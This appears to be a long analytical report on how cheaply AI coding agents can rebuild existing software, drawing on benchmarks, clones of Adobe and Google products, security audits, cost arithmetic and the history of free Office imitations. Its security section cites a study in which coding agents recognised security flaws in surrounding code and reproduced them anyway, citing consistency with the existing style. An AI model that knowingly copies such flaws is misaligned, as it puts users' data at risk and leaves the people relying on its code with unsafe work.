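Kimi K3 took both this test and SWE-Recreation. It solved only 5 of the 17 projects. It ran out of time on one, but passed at least 81% of the hidden tests on each of the other 16. When it had to learn what to build from the screen, it fully reproduced 23% of the workflows.

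The two tests differ in more than the specification, so we can't attribute the whole gap to exploration. Zero2Repo's projects are code libraries and command-line tools, with no screens to design. Zero2Repo also deliberately took 11 of them from well-known projects that the models had very likely seen in training. A cleaner experiment would have agents rebuild the same apps with and without a specification. Still, like the results from ProgramDistill, the games and the teams of agents on ProgramBench, the contrast suggests that much of the difficulty is finding out what to build.

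A real competitor can supply some of that knowledge by giving the agent the seller's help pages and tutorials, and by hiring people who use the product every day. The scores for agents working alone therefore probably understate how much of an app's visible, single-user behaviour a company could copy with an agent's help.

But Zero2Repo's specifications are better than anything an outsider could write, because models wrote them from the original source code and tests. For example, the specification for a project that reads configuration files says that a programmer can change how it converts decimal numbers without affecting whole numbers. Someone who only used the program could easily miss that rule, and so could the person writing its help pages.

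## Which real products have been copied with AI?

Developers have used coding agents to build working versions of several well-known products in a week or two each. Outsiders have tested the copies of Photoshop most thoroughly and found that they do simple jobs well but fail at harder ones. Agents have copied software more closely when it has public tests, which most commercial apps lack.

The table lists five attempts. The figures come from the makers, except for ArtCraft's time and cost.

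| Original | Who copied it | Time | Cost of AI use | How complete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photoshop | Brandon Thomas and contributors (ArtCraft) | About 2 weeks to a first version | Perhaps $50,000 | 46% ready for professional work |
| Google Sheets | A team at Warp | Under a week | – | "Not as good as the real thing" |
| C compiler | An Anthropic researcher with 16 agents | 2 weeks | About $20,000 | Compiles the core of Linux |
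| Next.js, a toolkit for building websites | One Cloudflare engineer | 1 week | About $1,100 | 94% of the functions programmers can call |
| Jev, a small AI model | Cloudflare | 2 weeks | – | – |

### ArtCraft's copies of Adobe's apps

In October 2026, Thomas released free, open-source replacements for seven Adobe apps, including Photoshop, Illustrator and the video editor Premiere. Thomas, a programmer with 15 years of experience, built the apps with Claude Opus 5.5, according to TechSpot's *Software is over*. The Photoshop replacement took two weeks, according to *ArtCraft* (2026), an article on the photo-editing tutorial site PHLEARN. Thomas worked from published specifications and from what Adobe's apps visibly do, without copying their source code, as Ardan Labs' *AI Cloned Adobe's Software* (2026) explains.

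The cost is less certain. A developer who writes as Shokunin Studio spent months tracking "vibe-coded" copies of Adobe's apps, meaning ones that people build mainly by telling an AI what they want. The developer estimated that the largest project had used more than $50,000 worth of tokens in two weeks. *A Dozen Vibe-Coded Photoshops, and Zero Decent Brushstrokes* (Hermes, 2026), a post on an AI-written blog, summarizes the findings but doesn't name the project, which is probably ArtCraft. Photon Studio, another Photoshop rival, cost only $2,000, according to *This vibecoded image editor cost $2,000 to build* (Walker, 2026).

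These sums leave out the developers' time. The largest project had 165 developers, who were submitting hundreds of changes a day through Claude. If each gave five hours a week, valued at $75 an hour, two weeks of their time would come to about $124,000, more than twice the token bill.

InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026) reports that Thomas initially promised "100% parity within a month", then told users of the programmers' forum Hacker News that the project was "not anywhere close to ready". Both statements could seem reasonable given the project's own estimates. According to Neely's *When rebuilding software gets cheap* (2026), the project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub said in November that PhotoCraft, the Photoshop copy, had about 76% of Photoshop's range of features but was only 46% ready for professional work. The 76% figure is itself uncertain, since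 ArtCraft's founder told a conference that same month that the copy had passed 60% feature parity.

An app can have a feature that is still no use for a particular job. *ArtCraft review* (Popular AI, 2026) found that PhotoCraft's biggest weakness for professionals was its unreliable handling of PSD files, Photoshop's own format, which stores text, photos and effects as separate layers. Suppose a client sends a designer a poster as a PSD file. PhotoCraft might display the poster correctly but lose some of the layer information when it saves the file. The designer would see nothing wrong, but the client could no longer edit the headline.

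Other reviewers had similar experiences. Ernie Smith, writing in Tedium's *What ArtCraft’s Vibe-Coded Apps Say About Adobe* (2026), was editing an image within a couple of minutes and could imagine using the apps to lay out a small magazine. But the colour pickers were rough, and the page-layout app found Smith's fonts only after an update that had come out minutes earlier. Creative Bloq's *I tried those free AI-coded Adobe Creative Cloud clones* praises the apps' easy installation and small size, at most about 50 megabytes each compared with several gigabytes for Adobe's. Ardan Labs' summary of the same test lists problems with colour profiles, precise masking (selecting part of an image to edit) and high-resolution video. The Premiere copy couldn't open or save Premiere's project files.

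According to Hermes, Shokunin Studio found that the clones also slowed badly on images larger than about 8,000 by 8,000 pixels, or 64 megapixels. Some professional cameras take 100-megapixel photos, which Photoshop handles smoothly. None of the dozen clones had a brush engine, the code that turns hand movements into strokes, as good as Photoshop's. Some people on Hacker News replied that most Photoshop users don't pay for the brush engine, and that one clone opened in about a second while Photoshop took thirty. Both points are fair, and someone who crops holiday photos may already prefer the clone.

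Progress on the harder problems looks slow. In October, the project's roadmap estimated that PhotoCraft was 45% ready for real work and needed another 2,300 to 4,100 agent-hours to reach full parity. Ten agents running day and night would finish that in 10 to 17 days, but about six weeks later the readiness estimate had risen only to 46%. The makers may have started scoring more strictly, as they did once before after users began reporting faults. If they didn't, either the roadmap was far too optimistic or agent time isn't what limits the project. Someone has to notice that a brush lags or that a client's file comes back damaged before an agent can fix it.

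Nobody has published a count of regular users. According to Neely, ArtCraft claims about 1.7 million downloads a day across 17 apps, which would be about 51 million a month. Those downloads can't be counted as separate people, because one person may download several apps and then each new version, and some of the apps had new versions almost daily in October. Popular AI advises readers to test ArtCraft on copies of their own projects before cancelling Adobe.

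The apps bring in no subscription income. Thomas plans to cover part of the development costs by selling access to AI image and video models, according to TechSpot.

### Google Sheets and Jev

Much less is known about the copy of Google's spreadsheet that Lloyd and colleagues built at Warp. The original took Google years and dozens of engineers. Lloyd calls the copy "functionally comparable" but gives no cost, test results or number of users, and doesn't say whether several people can edit a sheet at once, which is one of the main reasons to use Google's version.

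Lloyd also spent nearly eight years as the principal engineer on Google's office apps. Someone who helped design Sheets already knows much of what an agent would otherwise have to find out, including which parts are hard to get right. The clone is therefore good evidence of what an expert can do with agents, but weaker evidence of what a newcomer could do.

The start-up TypeSafe took two years to develop Jev, a model that makes decisions for other software. Cloudflare, which runs a large network that delivers websites, built a copy in two weeks (Neely, 2026, *A two-year moat, copied in two weeks*). Michelle Chen, who runs Cloudflare's AI platform, said the hard part was over once TypeSafe had shown what the product was and what its interface should look like.

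Comparing two years with two weeks exaggerates how much faster it has become to build software. TypeSafe's two years included deciding what to make, and presumably some ideas that failed. Cloudflare did none of that work, and it already had engineers, computers and customers. Imitators could always skip some of the inventor's work, even before AI. Neely doesn't say how much of the work coding agents did, or how closely the copy matches Jev on the same inputs.

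### Why public tests make copying easier

A test suite is a collection of small programs that check whether software behaves correctly. Open-source developers often publish their test suites, so anyone who wants to copy the software can give an agent hundreds or thousands of exact examples of what it should do.

Anthropic's C compiler shows how much this helps. A compiler translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The C programming language has a published standard, large public test suites, and free compilers such as GCC to compare against. An Anthropic researcher had 16 copies of Claude work in parallel, and they wrote about 100,000 lines of code. Anthropic says the resulting compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites it was run on.

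The existing compiler, GCC, also helped the agents work in parallel. When they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, they all ran into the same bug and got in each other's way. The researcher then had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler do the rest. If the kernel failed, the fault was in the files the new compiler had handled, so different agents could look for different bugs. The finished compiler still relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran more slowly than GCC's.

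Cloudflare's engineer had similar advantages with Next.js. The toolkit has detailed public documentation and an extensive test suite, and the engineer adapted many of those tests for the copy. But the tests missed several security flaws, which Vercel, the company behind Next.js, reported soon after the copy's release. Vercel rated two of them critical.

As in MirrorCode, visible tests let an agent learn about unusual cases and check its own work. A failed test usually shows which part of the program needs fixing, which makes it easier to divide the work between agents.

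Open standards also help, because they publicly define what a correct file or command looks like. ArtCraft's apps fit this pattern. Popular AI rates VectorCraft, the copy of Illustrator, among the strongest in the suite, and says it works best where open formats such as SVG and PDF are acceptable. PhotoCraft's main weakness is with PSD, a format that Adobe controls. Vector drawing may also be easier to program than photo editing, so the formats probably don't explain the whole difference.

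Moving software to new hardware is another job with a clear right answer. According to Neely, Anthropic said its newest model had cut the work of getting Claude to run on AMD's chips from as much as a year to about three days. The engineers already had a working version on other chips to compare against.

No public test suite covers the feel of Photoshop's brush or the rules behind Slack's notifications. So how quickly agents rebuilt a compiler is a poor guide to how quickly they could rebuild a typical business app.

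### Bain's copies of takeover targets

Some copies are not meant to be sold. The consulting firm Bain & Company uses AI tools to recreate rough versions of products made by companies its clients may buy, according to LeadDev's *If anyone can vibe code a product, who needs developers?* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. One private equity firm reportedly dropped its bid after seeing what Bain could rebuild.

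The exercise is meant to show how much of a company's value comes from its features. Suppose the owners of a scheduling app want $200 million for the business, and consultants can reproduce its main features for $1 million. A buyer who wants only the features should refuse. Anyone who pays the full price is paying about $199 million for other things, such as the existing customers, their data and the company's reputation, and should check that those are worth the money.

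Even though the code is easy to replace, $200 million may still be a bargain if the app's customers pay $40 million a year and hardly ever leave. The buyer can learn from the copy where to look for the value, but not how long the customers will stay.

Carl Austin, a managing director at the consultancy Slalom, told LeadDev that using clones in this way is "somewhat of a gimmick". It is hard to tell from a rough copy whether the original is secure, well organised or able to handle more customers, and Austin thinks the hardest things to reproduce are usually outside the code. LeadDev also cites a test of 200 programming tasks in which an agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced working solutions to 61% of the tasks but secure ones to only 10.5%. That model dates from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but the result shows that a copy could impress a bidder in a demonstration and still be unsafe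 to sell.

The abandoned bid is a second-hand story about one unnamed deal, and nobody has reported what happened to the target company afterwards. If it is accurate, easy copying can cost a software company's owners money before any rival has taken a customer, because the fear that someone will build a competitor may be enough to put off a buyer.

### Early signs or selected successes?

The strongest reason to expect many more copies is how quickly these appeared. In May 2026, a programmer known as gizmo64k asked in an essay where all the vibe-coded Photoshops were, and answered that "the category is empty". The essay drew 372 comments on Hacker News, and nobody produced a counterexample, according to Hermes. By October, Shokunin Studio had counted about a dozen attempts to copy Photoshop and other Adobe apps, along with dozens of offshoots.

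Some developers of less famous software worry that the same will happen to them. *The source code was the moat. But not anymore* describes three days that the creator of rqlite, a free database that runs across several machines, spent working with coding agents. Features that had been put off for years took a fraction of the expected time. Anyone could always read rqlite's code, but starting again would have taken years, and that protected it from copying. Its creator now worries that somebody will do it, though the article doesn't report an actual rival. The same tools were also helping rqlite improve faster than it had in a long time, so a copier would have to keep up with those improvements, and companies such as Adobe can use agents to improve their products too.

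These examples may not generalise to other developers and products. Thomas was a veteran programmer, Lloyd had built the original Sheets, and the engineers at Anthropic and Cloudflare were specialists working on products that suited the method. Most of them also stood to gain from the publicity. Warp and Anthropic sell coding tools, Cloudflare competes with Vercel, and ArtCraft draws attention to a business that sells AI models. People who try to clone an app and give up after a weekend rarely announce it, so public examples tend to make copying look easier than it is.

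One working compiler proves that agents can write a compiler, no matter how many failed attempts went unreported. But we can't use five successes, chosen by the people who achieved them, to estimate what share of existing apps would be equally easy to copy.

Shokunin Studio's count is more useful for that purpose because it includes poor attempts. None of the about a dozen attempts matched Photoshop's brush engine or its speed on very large images. Photoshop is unusually hard to copy after decades of development, so clones of a simple invoicing or booking app should get much closer to the original. SWE-Recreation chose its 54 apps before the agents' results were known, and many of those apps are far simpler than Photoshop. The best system still reproduced fewer than a quarter of the workflows in full. But those agents worked alone, whereas Thomas and Lloyd could see what was wrong with a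 copy and tell the agent to fix it.

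## Does cheap code make a whole product cheap?

Agents can write some programs dozens or even hundreds of times more cheaply than people can. The cost of the whole product falls much less, because somebody still has to find out what to build, check it, secure it, run it, support its users and keep changing it. Agents are also getting better at several of these jobs, but the evidence there is more mixed.

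### How much cheaper is the code?

In the MirrorCode test that Rein announced, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the biology toolkit gotree for $251, a job that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. At an assumed $4,000 a week, or about $208,000 a year, the engineer would cost between $8,000 and $68,000, about 32 to 271 times as much as the agent.

The $251 covers only the model. If an engineer spends a day setting up the job and checking the result, that adds $800, about three times the cost of the agent's 14 hours of work. The total rises to $1,051, and the agent's cost advantage shrinks to between 8 and 65 times.

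### What a product costs over its life

No single study gives a good breakdown of a software product's lifetime cost, so the share for each stage has to come from studies that measured different things. Bain (2025) estimates that writing and testing code takes 25–35% of the time from first idea to launch. The rest goes to work such as finding out what customers need, planning, design and release.

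Surveys of developers give a finer breakdown, but only of how developers spend their own time. These figures come from *The AI-Native Developer*, an article in the computing magazine ACM Queue.

| Activity | Share of a developer's week |
| --- | --- |
| Writing code | 14% |
| Meetings | 13% |
| Security and compliance | 11% |
| Debugging | 11% |
| Designing systems | 9% |
| Customer support | 7% |
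| Reviewing other people's code | 6% |
| Documentation, testing, mentoring, administration and other work | 29% |

*Time Warp* (2025), a survey of Microsoft developers, puts coding's share slightly lower, at about 11%. The two sources may share some data, so they don't fully confirm each other. Neither includes the cost of servers or non-developer support staff, which would make coding an even smaller share of the total cost.

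The usual figures for changing software after launch are much larger. Koskinen's *Software Maintenance Costs* (2015) lists eight studies from 1979 to 2000 that put maintenance at just over 50% to more than 90% of the total cost. In *Lessons Learned from the ISBSG Maintenance & Support Dataset*, Minkiewicz writes that maintenance is generally believed to make up 65–85% of the cost of owning an application, but notes that there are very few recent studies. In 2025 GAO, the US Congress's auditor, reported that federal agencies typically spend about 80% of their technology budget of over $100 billion on operating and maintaining existing systems.

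Several of these numbers are shares of one year's budget, though people often quote them as if four-fifths of a product's cost came after launch. An organisation that has accumulated software for thirty years will spend most of this year's money on old systems, even if each one was expensive to build and is fairly cheap to keep. The federal figure also includes hardware and the cost of running it.

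According to the studies that Koskinen collected, about 75% of maintenance spending goes on enhancements rather than bug fixes, and maintainers spend about half their time working out what the existing code does. Coding agents can help with both, so AI could lower the cost of a product even when maintenance makes up a large share of it.

Testing may be harder to reduce. Reifer, Allen and colleagues (2010), in *Software Maintenance*, studied nearly forty US Army and Air Force weapons projects and found that testing and retesting took up the vast majority of the technical work. Many of the original developers had added to that work by not handing over a set of tests. Weapons need more testing than a booking app does, but anyone who changes an existing product must check that the old features still work.

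### What happens to the total

Suppose a product costs $10 million over its life and 30% of this is coding, including coding for later updates. If coding becomes 50 times cheaper, its cost falls from $3 million to $60,000. The other $7 million stays the same, so the total falls to $7.06 million, a saving of only 29%. If AI also halves the other costs, the total falls to $3.56 million, a saving of 64%.

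In general, if coding makes up a share s of the cost and becomes c times cheaper, while everything else becomes r times cheaper:

new cost / old cost = s/c + (1 − s)/r

The 30% is an assumption, and the right figure depends on how much of the maintenance is coding. The table shows the saving for three shares if coding becomes 50 times cheaper.

| Coding's share of lifetime cost | Saving if nothing else changes | Saving if everything else halves |
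| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 15% | 57% |
| 30% | 29% | 64% |
| 60% | 59% | 79% |

If coding is 30% of the total cost, the wide range in the gotree estimate hardly matters. Making code 32 times cheaper saves 29.1% of the total, and making it 271 times cheaper saves 29.9%. Halving all the other costs instead would save 35%, more than the 30% saved if code were free.

If coding takes 14% of developers' time, an agent that made it instantaneous would let them get about 16% more done. Companies report productivity gains of roughly this size. DX's *Current impact of AI on engineering velocity* reports that most organisations complete about 10–15% more code changes with AI, with a median gain nearer 8%. DX sells software for measuring developers' productivity. Bain found gains of 10–15% from AI assistants, but 25–30% at some companies that had reorganised the whole process around AI. Bain's figures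 date from 2025, when agents were much weaker, and Bain sells advice on such reorganisations.

### Changing the same code again and again

Most coding benchmarks end when the program works. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) continues past that point, with 36 problems split into 196 stages. The agent writes a program for the first stage of each problem, then has to extend its own code as new requirements arrive. It never sees the tests, and it starts each stage with no record of its earlier conversation.

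In one problem, an agent has to build a tool that searches source code. The first version only has to handle Python files. Later versions must add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that wrote every part of the first version specifically for Python will have a lot to rewrite.

None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. This standard is strict because each stage repeats the tests from earlier ones, so a single early mistake can make every later stage fail. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of stages when only the tests for new requirements were counted, and 66.8% when only the tests for the main features were counted. The average cost of a stage rose by a factor of 2.2 between the first and the last, but this may be because the later requirements were harder.

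The researchers also measured the code's verbosity and erosion. Code is verbose if it repeats other code or matches known wasteful patterns. Erosion is the extent to which a program's logic is concentrated in a few tangled functions. To calculate it, they weight each function by its number of independent paths times the square root of its length, then take the share of the total weight in functions with more than 10 paths. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts. In one attempt, the main function in Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, as the agent kept adding near-identical branches.

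| | Verbosity | Erosion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 473 human-run Python projects, average | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Agents in the original study, average | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest-scoring run | 0.16 | 0.56 |

The last row comes from Snorkel AI's current *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard. (Snorkel AI, which sells data for training and testing AI, helped fund the benchmark.) By this measure, GPT-6 Astra's code is less padded than the average human project's, though still more tangled. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agents, because many of the human projects had been maintained for years.

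Correctness has improved far less. The best score for passing every test rose only from 14.8% to 16.3% by November, while the share of ProgramBench programs that the best model almost resolved rose from 3% to 70.5%. The scoring may be partly responsible, since a few hidden tests that depend on unstated details could keep every model's score low. On the main features alone, the best score rose from 67% to 74%. Still, agents have improved much faster at copying a finished program than at extending their own work without breaking anything.

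Coding agents are cheap to run. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $3.87 per stage, about what an engineer paid $4,000 for a 40-hour week earns in two minutes. The main obstacle is finding out which of the agent's changes broke something.

### Would the people in charge accept the work?

Code that passes its tests can still cause trouble for whoever changes it next. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 open-source maintainers to write tasks based on their own code and to specify what would make them reject a change. Each maintainer spent over 40 hours per task. A solution scores zero if it fails any essential requirement, and otherwise earns points for quality.

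In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. It used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the other lines directly. Users would see the same text, but if someone later changed the function to save warnings to a file, the file would get only the first line of that warning, so the maintainer would reject the work.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the second version, which came out on 27 October with larger tasks and stricter requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Kimi K3 17.7%. Because a rejected solution scores zero and an accepted one at most 100%, Opus 5.5 must have met the essential requirements at least 45.5% of the time. Cognition sells Devin, a coding agent, so it gains from interest in agents, though a test that shows their limits doesn't obviously promote them.

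Companies' private code adds another difficulty, because it contains business rules that an agent can't have learned from public examples. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a September test on code licensed from real companies. Eight combinations of model and coding tool attempted each of 10 tasks eight times. Fable 5.1 came first, completing 38.8% of its attempts.

One of those tasks was to fix invoices that were going out without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, others needed an outside service to provide the rate for the buyer's address, and exempt customers owed no tax. If the outside service rejected an address, the program had to report the problem but still send the invoice. The programming isn't difficult, but a mistake means charging customers the wrong amount.

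With only 10 tasks, each counts for ten percentage points, so a different selection could easily change the ranking, but it would not remove the large contrast with results on public software. When Ruby on Rails (2026), a popular free toolkit for building websites, tested models on 21 tasks of its own in September, Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs (92%), at a total cost of $75. One difference is that a model knows a famous toolkit from its training but has to work out a company's tax rules from the code, though the tasks differ in other ways too.

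A copier would start with new code and no old business rules. But it would add rules as customers asked for exceptions, and its agents would then face problems like the one with the invoices.

### Security flaws

An app can work in a demonstration and still let strangers read its customers' data. For *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) collected 9,041 open-source apps in which AI had written at least 90% of the code, and audited 200 that were live on the internet. They found at least one vulnerability in 91% of the audited apps. Of the 1,186 vulnerabilities they found in total, they rated 65.77% critical or high in severity. Many involved broken access control, which lets users see or change things they shouldn't. One healthcare platform exposed a large amount of customer information this way.

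The researchers didn't audit human-written apps for comparison, so the 91% doesn't show that AI writes less secure apps than people do. Many of the apps probably had a single maker and no security review. A company that planned to sell a copy would presumably take more care.

Asking for security helps somewhat. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each build 100 web apps twice, once with an extra paragraph of security requirements and once without. With the paragraph, automatic scanners reported about a third fewer problems, but the apps relied on roughly twice as many outside software packages. Whoever runs such an app has to watch those packages for newly discovered flaws and update them, so later maintenance cancels part of the saving. The scanners' reports are only a rough guide, since nobody confirmed that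 an attacker could exploit the problems they listed.

Companies that sell security testing disagree about whether newer models write more secure code. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* puts the average pass rate on its security tasks at 56% and says it hasn't changed in four years. The best of the 11 newly tested models, GPT-5.5, reached 68%. Xint found 434 exploitable flaws in a few AI-built or AI-modified apps, according to SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws*. Very few were injection flaws, in which an attacker slips commands into an input box, and Xint concluded that models had improved at avoiding them. Flaws that let users reach other people's data made up 11% of the total in small new apps and 28% of the total in a larger existing one.

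Early security flaws can also spread as a product grows. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that agents write less secure code when the code around it is insecure. In at least 64.2% of cases, they recognised the flaw and copied it anyway, often citing consistency with the existing style. A cheap first version with bad security could therefore make every later feature riskier.

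### Will upkeep become cheap too?

Agents already do some kinds of upkeep very well, such as migration, which means moving a large body of code from an outdated tool to a newer one. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes how Airbnb used AI to move its tests to a new tool in six weeks in early 2025. About four days of automated runs completed 97% of the work, and engineers finished the rest in another week with AI's help. A year later, Asana spent two weeks on what was probably a similar job. Such jobs had often been too slow to be worth doing. They also suit agents unusually well, because the old version shows what the new one should do.

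Private code may not stay difficult for AI models for long either. On Real-SWE, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 16.2% of its runs, and the newer GPT-6 Astra completed 33.8%. Ten tasks are too few to establish a trend, but a doubling between two models from the same company is still meaningful evidence of improvement.

Agents can also find many of the security flaws that agents create. In Deng and colleagues' study, four AI audits of each app took a total of about 39 minutes of computing time. The researchers merged duplicate reports with AI's help, and another agent then tried to confirm each problem. Human experts reviewed the 1,287 problems it confirmed and kept 1,186, or about 92%. But an attacker can run the same kind of audit on a rival's new app, so its seller has to fix the flaws as quickly as others can find them.

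These improvements make it plausible that AI will halve non-coding costs, as in the more generous of the two calculations above, but it would be a mistake to assume those costs will fall fiftyfold. Servers still cost money when an agent manages them, and someone at the company must still answer for a wrong tax bill or a leaked medical record. A firm that builds an app only for its own staff avoids some of these costs, but not all.

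A copier also has the advantage of not having to discover what customers want. The original company paid for interviews, prototypes and features that nobody used, while the copier sees only the features the company kept. Good figures for the cost of those failures are hard to find. Bain's estimate implies that 65–75% of the time before launch goes to work other than writing and testing code. A copier can skip some of that work, but not all of it, because it includes planning and release.

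If $2 million of the $10 million product's cost went on finding out what to build, a copier might instead spend $500,000 studying the original. Before coding agents, the copy would have cost $8.5 million. With coding 50 times cheaper, it costs $5.56 million, 44% less than the original. If AI also halves the other costs, the copy costs $2.81 million, or 72% less than the original. Before agents, a copier needed a large team of programmers to benefit from the saving on discovery.

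The cost of entry can fall further than these totals suggest, even if staying in business is still expensive. Most spending on servers, support and later changes comes after launch, and a newcomer whose product fails can stop paying for them.

The copier's saving on discovery also lasts only while it follows the original. If three-quarters of maintenance spending goes on enhancements, most decisions about what to build come after the first version. A copier can wait to see which of the original's new features succeed and have an agent rebuild those, but its customers will always get them later. To offer anything the original doesn't have, it must pay for its own failed experiments.

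## Did easier programming since the 1990s destroy older software businesses?

Programming has become much easier since the 1990s, and free imitations of several famous products have existed for decades. Most of the original products survived, and Microsoft Office earns far more now than it did when its first free imitations appeared. But commercial Unix, an operating system for large servers, lost most of its market to free and cheaper rivals, and free imitations of the phone game Threes became more popular than the original within weeks.

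### More programmers with better tools

SlashData (2019), a firm that surveys programmers, estimated that just under 19 million people worldwide were developing software at the start of that year. SlashData's *Global Developer Population* (2025) puts the number at 48.4 million, about two and a half times as many. Comparable worldwide figures for the 1990s are hard to find.

Some of the new developers write little code. SlashData counts anyone involved in a software project in any capacity. The number using visual tools that need little or no programming rose from 5 million to nearly 9 million in three years. But the number of professional developers also rose, from 21.8 million in early 2022 to 36.5 million in early 2025, according to SlashData's *There are 47.2 million developers in the world* (2025). The share of developers aged 18 to 24 fell from about 31% to 23% over the same period,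 so the average developer has probably become more experienced.

Better tools have probably done more than extra programmers to make old software easy to reproduce. The computer scientist Chisnall gives the example of the STANTEC ZEBRA, a 1950s computer. One way of programming it allowed only 150 instructions. According to the manual, this limit did not matter because nobody could write a working program that long. Chisnall says programmers now routinely write programs about a thousand times more complex in an afternoon.

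Most of the improvement comes from having to write less code rather than from writing it faster. A simple web page that changes with its data takes a couple of lines in PHP, a language for websites, but would take thousands in assembly language, which specifies each step the processor takes. Free libraries supply ready-made code for common jobs, and frameworks such as Django supply much of a basic website, including user accounts. Since 2006, programmers have also been able to rent servers from Amazon by the hour instead of buying them.

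As a result, a student can now write a basic version of much of the software that companies sold in the 1990s. Some students already did so then. Linus Torvalds began Linux, a free operating system modelled on Unix, at the University of Helsinki in 1991. Two students at Berkeley released GIMP, a free image editor, in 1996.

### Microsoft Office and its free copies

In August 1999, Sun Microsystems, which made servers and workstations, bought the German company behind StarOffice for $59.5 million. StarOffice was a set of office programs that included a word processor and a spreadsheet. Sun reportedly found this cheaper than buying Microsoft Office for its 42,000 employees. The price came to about $1,400 per employee.

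Sun then gave StarOffice away. People had downloaded this "Office-compatible clone" more than a million times by the end of November, according to ITPro Today's *Sun's StarOffice Play*. In 2000 Sun published the source code, which became the basis of OpenOffice.org and later LibreOffice. By 2004, OpenOffice.org reportedly had 14% of the large-company market.

Microsoft has competed with free copies of Office for 27 years. In the year to June 2026, it took in $102 billion from Microsoft 365 Commercial, which includes Office for organisations, according to its *Annual Report 10-K* (2026). In its 2000 financial year, the whole company took in about $23 billion. The division that sells Office, along with LinkedIn and some business software, now keeps about 60 cents of every dollar of revenue as operating profit.

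Microsoft is still gaining customers, too. It reported more than 450 million paid seats (one-person subscriptions) in January 2026, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results* (2026) estimates about 464 million by July. Seats grew by 6% over the year and revenue by 16%, so Microsoft took in roughly 10% more per seat. In one quarterly report, Microsoft attributed the rise in revenue per user to a higher-priced plan called E5 and to Copilot, its AI assistant.

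The revenue works out to about $220 per seat per year. A company with 1,000 employees therefore pays about $220,000 a year, although it could install LibreOffice for free.

But the company is buying much more than Word and Excel. The $102 billion also includes email, the chat tool Teams, security software and part of Windows. Microsoft kept adding to the package, so a free copy of its 1999 programs would replace less and less of what customers paid for. OpenOffice.org never included a counterpart to Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program, though users often asked for one.

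The copies also had trouble with customers' existing files. OpenOffice.org could open Word and Excel documents but supported only some of their macros, the small programs inside a document that automate tasks. An accounts department that produced its monthly report with Excel macros might have had to rewrite them before switching.

Free imitations of Microsoft Office, such as StarOffice, may still have reduced Microsoft's revenue, because a customer who can credibly threaten to switch can ask for a discount. Nobody knows what Microsoft would have charged if StarOffice had never existed.

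### Photoshop and GIMP

GIMP, which can crop, retouch and combine photos, has been free since 1996. Adobe still took in $21.5 billion from all its products in 2024.

Photoshop's survival is weaker evidence than Office's, because GIMP fell well behind on features that professionals use every day. From 1996, Photoshop users could change a photo's colours in a separate layer and adjust or undo the change later. GIMP got comparable editing for most of its filters only in version 3.0, in 2025. We therefore can't tell from Photoshop's history what professionals would do if a free program matched it.

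### Websites that a programmer could copy in a weekend

The basic code for some websites was never hard to write. In Coding Horror's *Code: It's Trivial*, Jeff Atwood, who co-founded the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, responds to people who thought they could build the site in a weekend. He quotes Benjamin Pollack, an outsider who had read its source code.

Pollack agreed that a developer could make a bare version of the site in a weekend. It needs one database table for questions, another for answers, and some plain web pages to display them. A framework such as Django provides the user accounts and comments. But Pollack thought developers who say they could build the site in a weekend picture only the database and forget the enormous amount of polish that makes a big site pleasant to use.

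Atwood had an incentive to make Stack Overflow sound hard to copy, but he conceded that its code was fairly trivial. The team of three had been working on it for almost a year. He wrote that improving the site usually meant doing something other than writing code, and listed 13 examples, including making pages load faster, answering support emails, organising conferences and holding elections for moderators. Coding agents can now help with several of these, including page speed, but they can't provide candidates for moderator elections.

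After 2022, Stack Overflow began losing programmers to AI assistants rather than to copies of the site, because the assistants had become able to answer many of their questions directly.

Westenberg (2026), in *The Hacker News tarpit*, describes copying an existing site, which Atwood's critics had only talked about doing. Westenberg used AI on a Saturday to build a working copy of Hacker News, a site where programmers share, vote on and discuss links. It took about three hours, or six by a later figure in the same essay. The copy has accounts, votes, comments and a similar ranking formula, but Westenberg expects that nobody else will ever use it.

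Hacker News began in 2007 with an existing audience of programmers and start-up founders who read the essays of Paul Graham, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Its main moderator has read and policed comments since about 2014. Several similar sites exist, including Lobsters, which Westenberg considers good. But readers go to Hacker News because other readers are there, and better software elsewhere doesn't give them a reason to move all at once.

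According to Westenberg, sites like this usually fall because of their own mistakes. Digg, an earlier link-sharing site, angered its users with a redesign, and they could move to Reddit. Easier programming could make such mistakes more dangerous, because unhappy users are more likely to find an alternative already running. But that alternative wouldn't be much use to them if nobody else was on it.

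Copies of Twitter also stayed small for years, until many users became unhappy with changes made after its sale in 2022. In July 2023, Meta launched Threads, which gained 100 million sign-ups in five days. People could join with their existing Instagram accounts, an advantage that a programmer who copied Twitter over a weekend could not have offered.

Hacker News is a poor test of whether copying destroys profits, because it is free to read and a copy can't undercut it on price. Westenberg also discusses note-taking apps, which are closer to ordinary software. Westenberg has tried about forty of them since 2015 but still uses a folder of plain text files, and presents this as proof that habits are hard to change. However, the text files are free, and app sellers might be more worried that a customer tried forty products and didn't need any of them.

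### How Linux replaced commercial Unix

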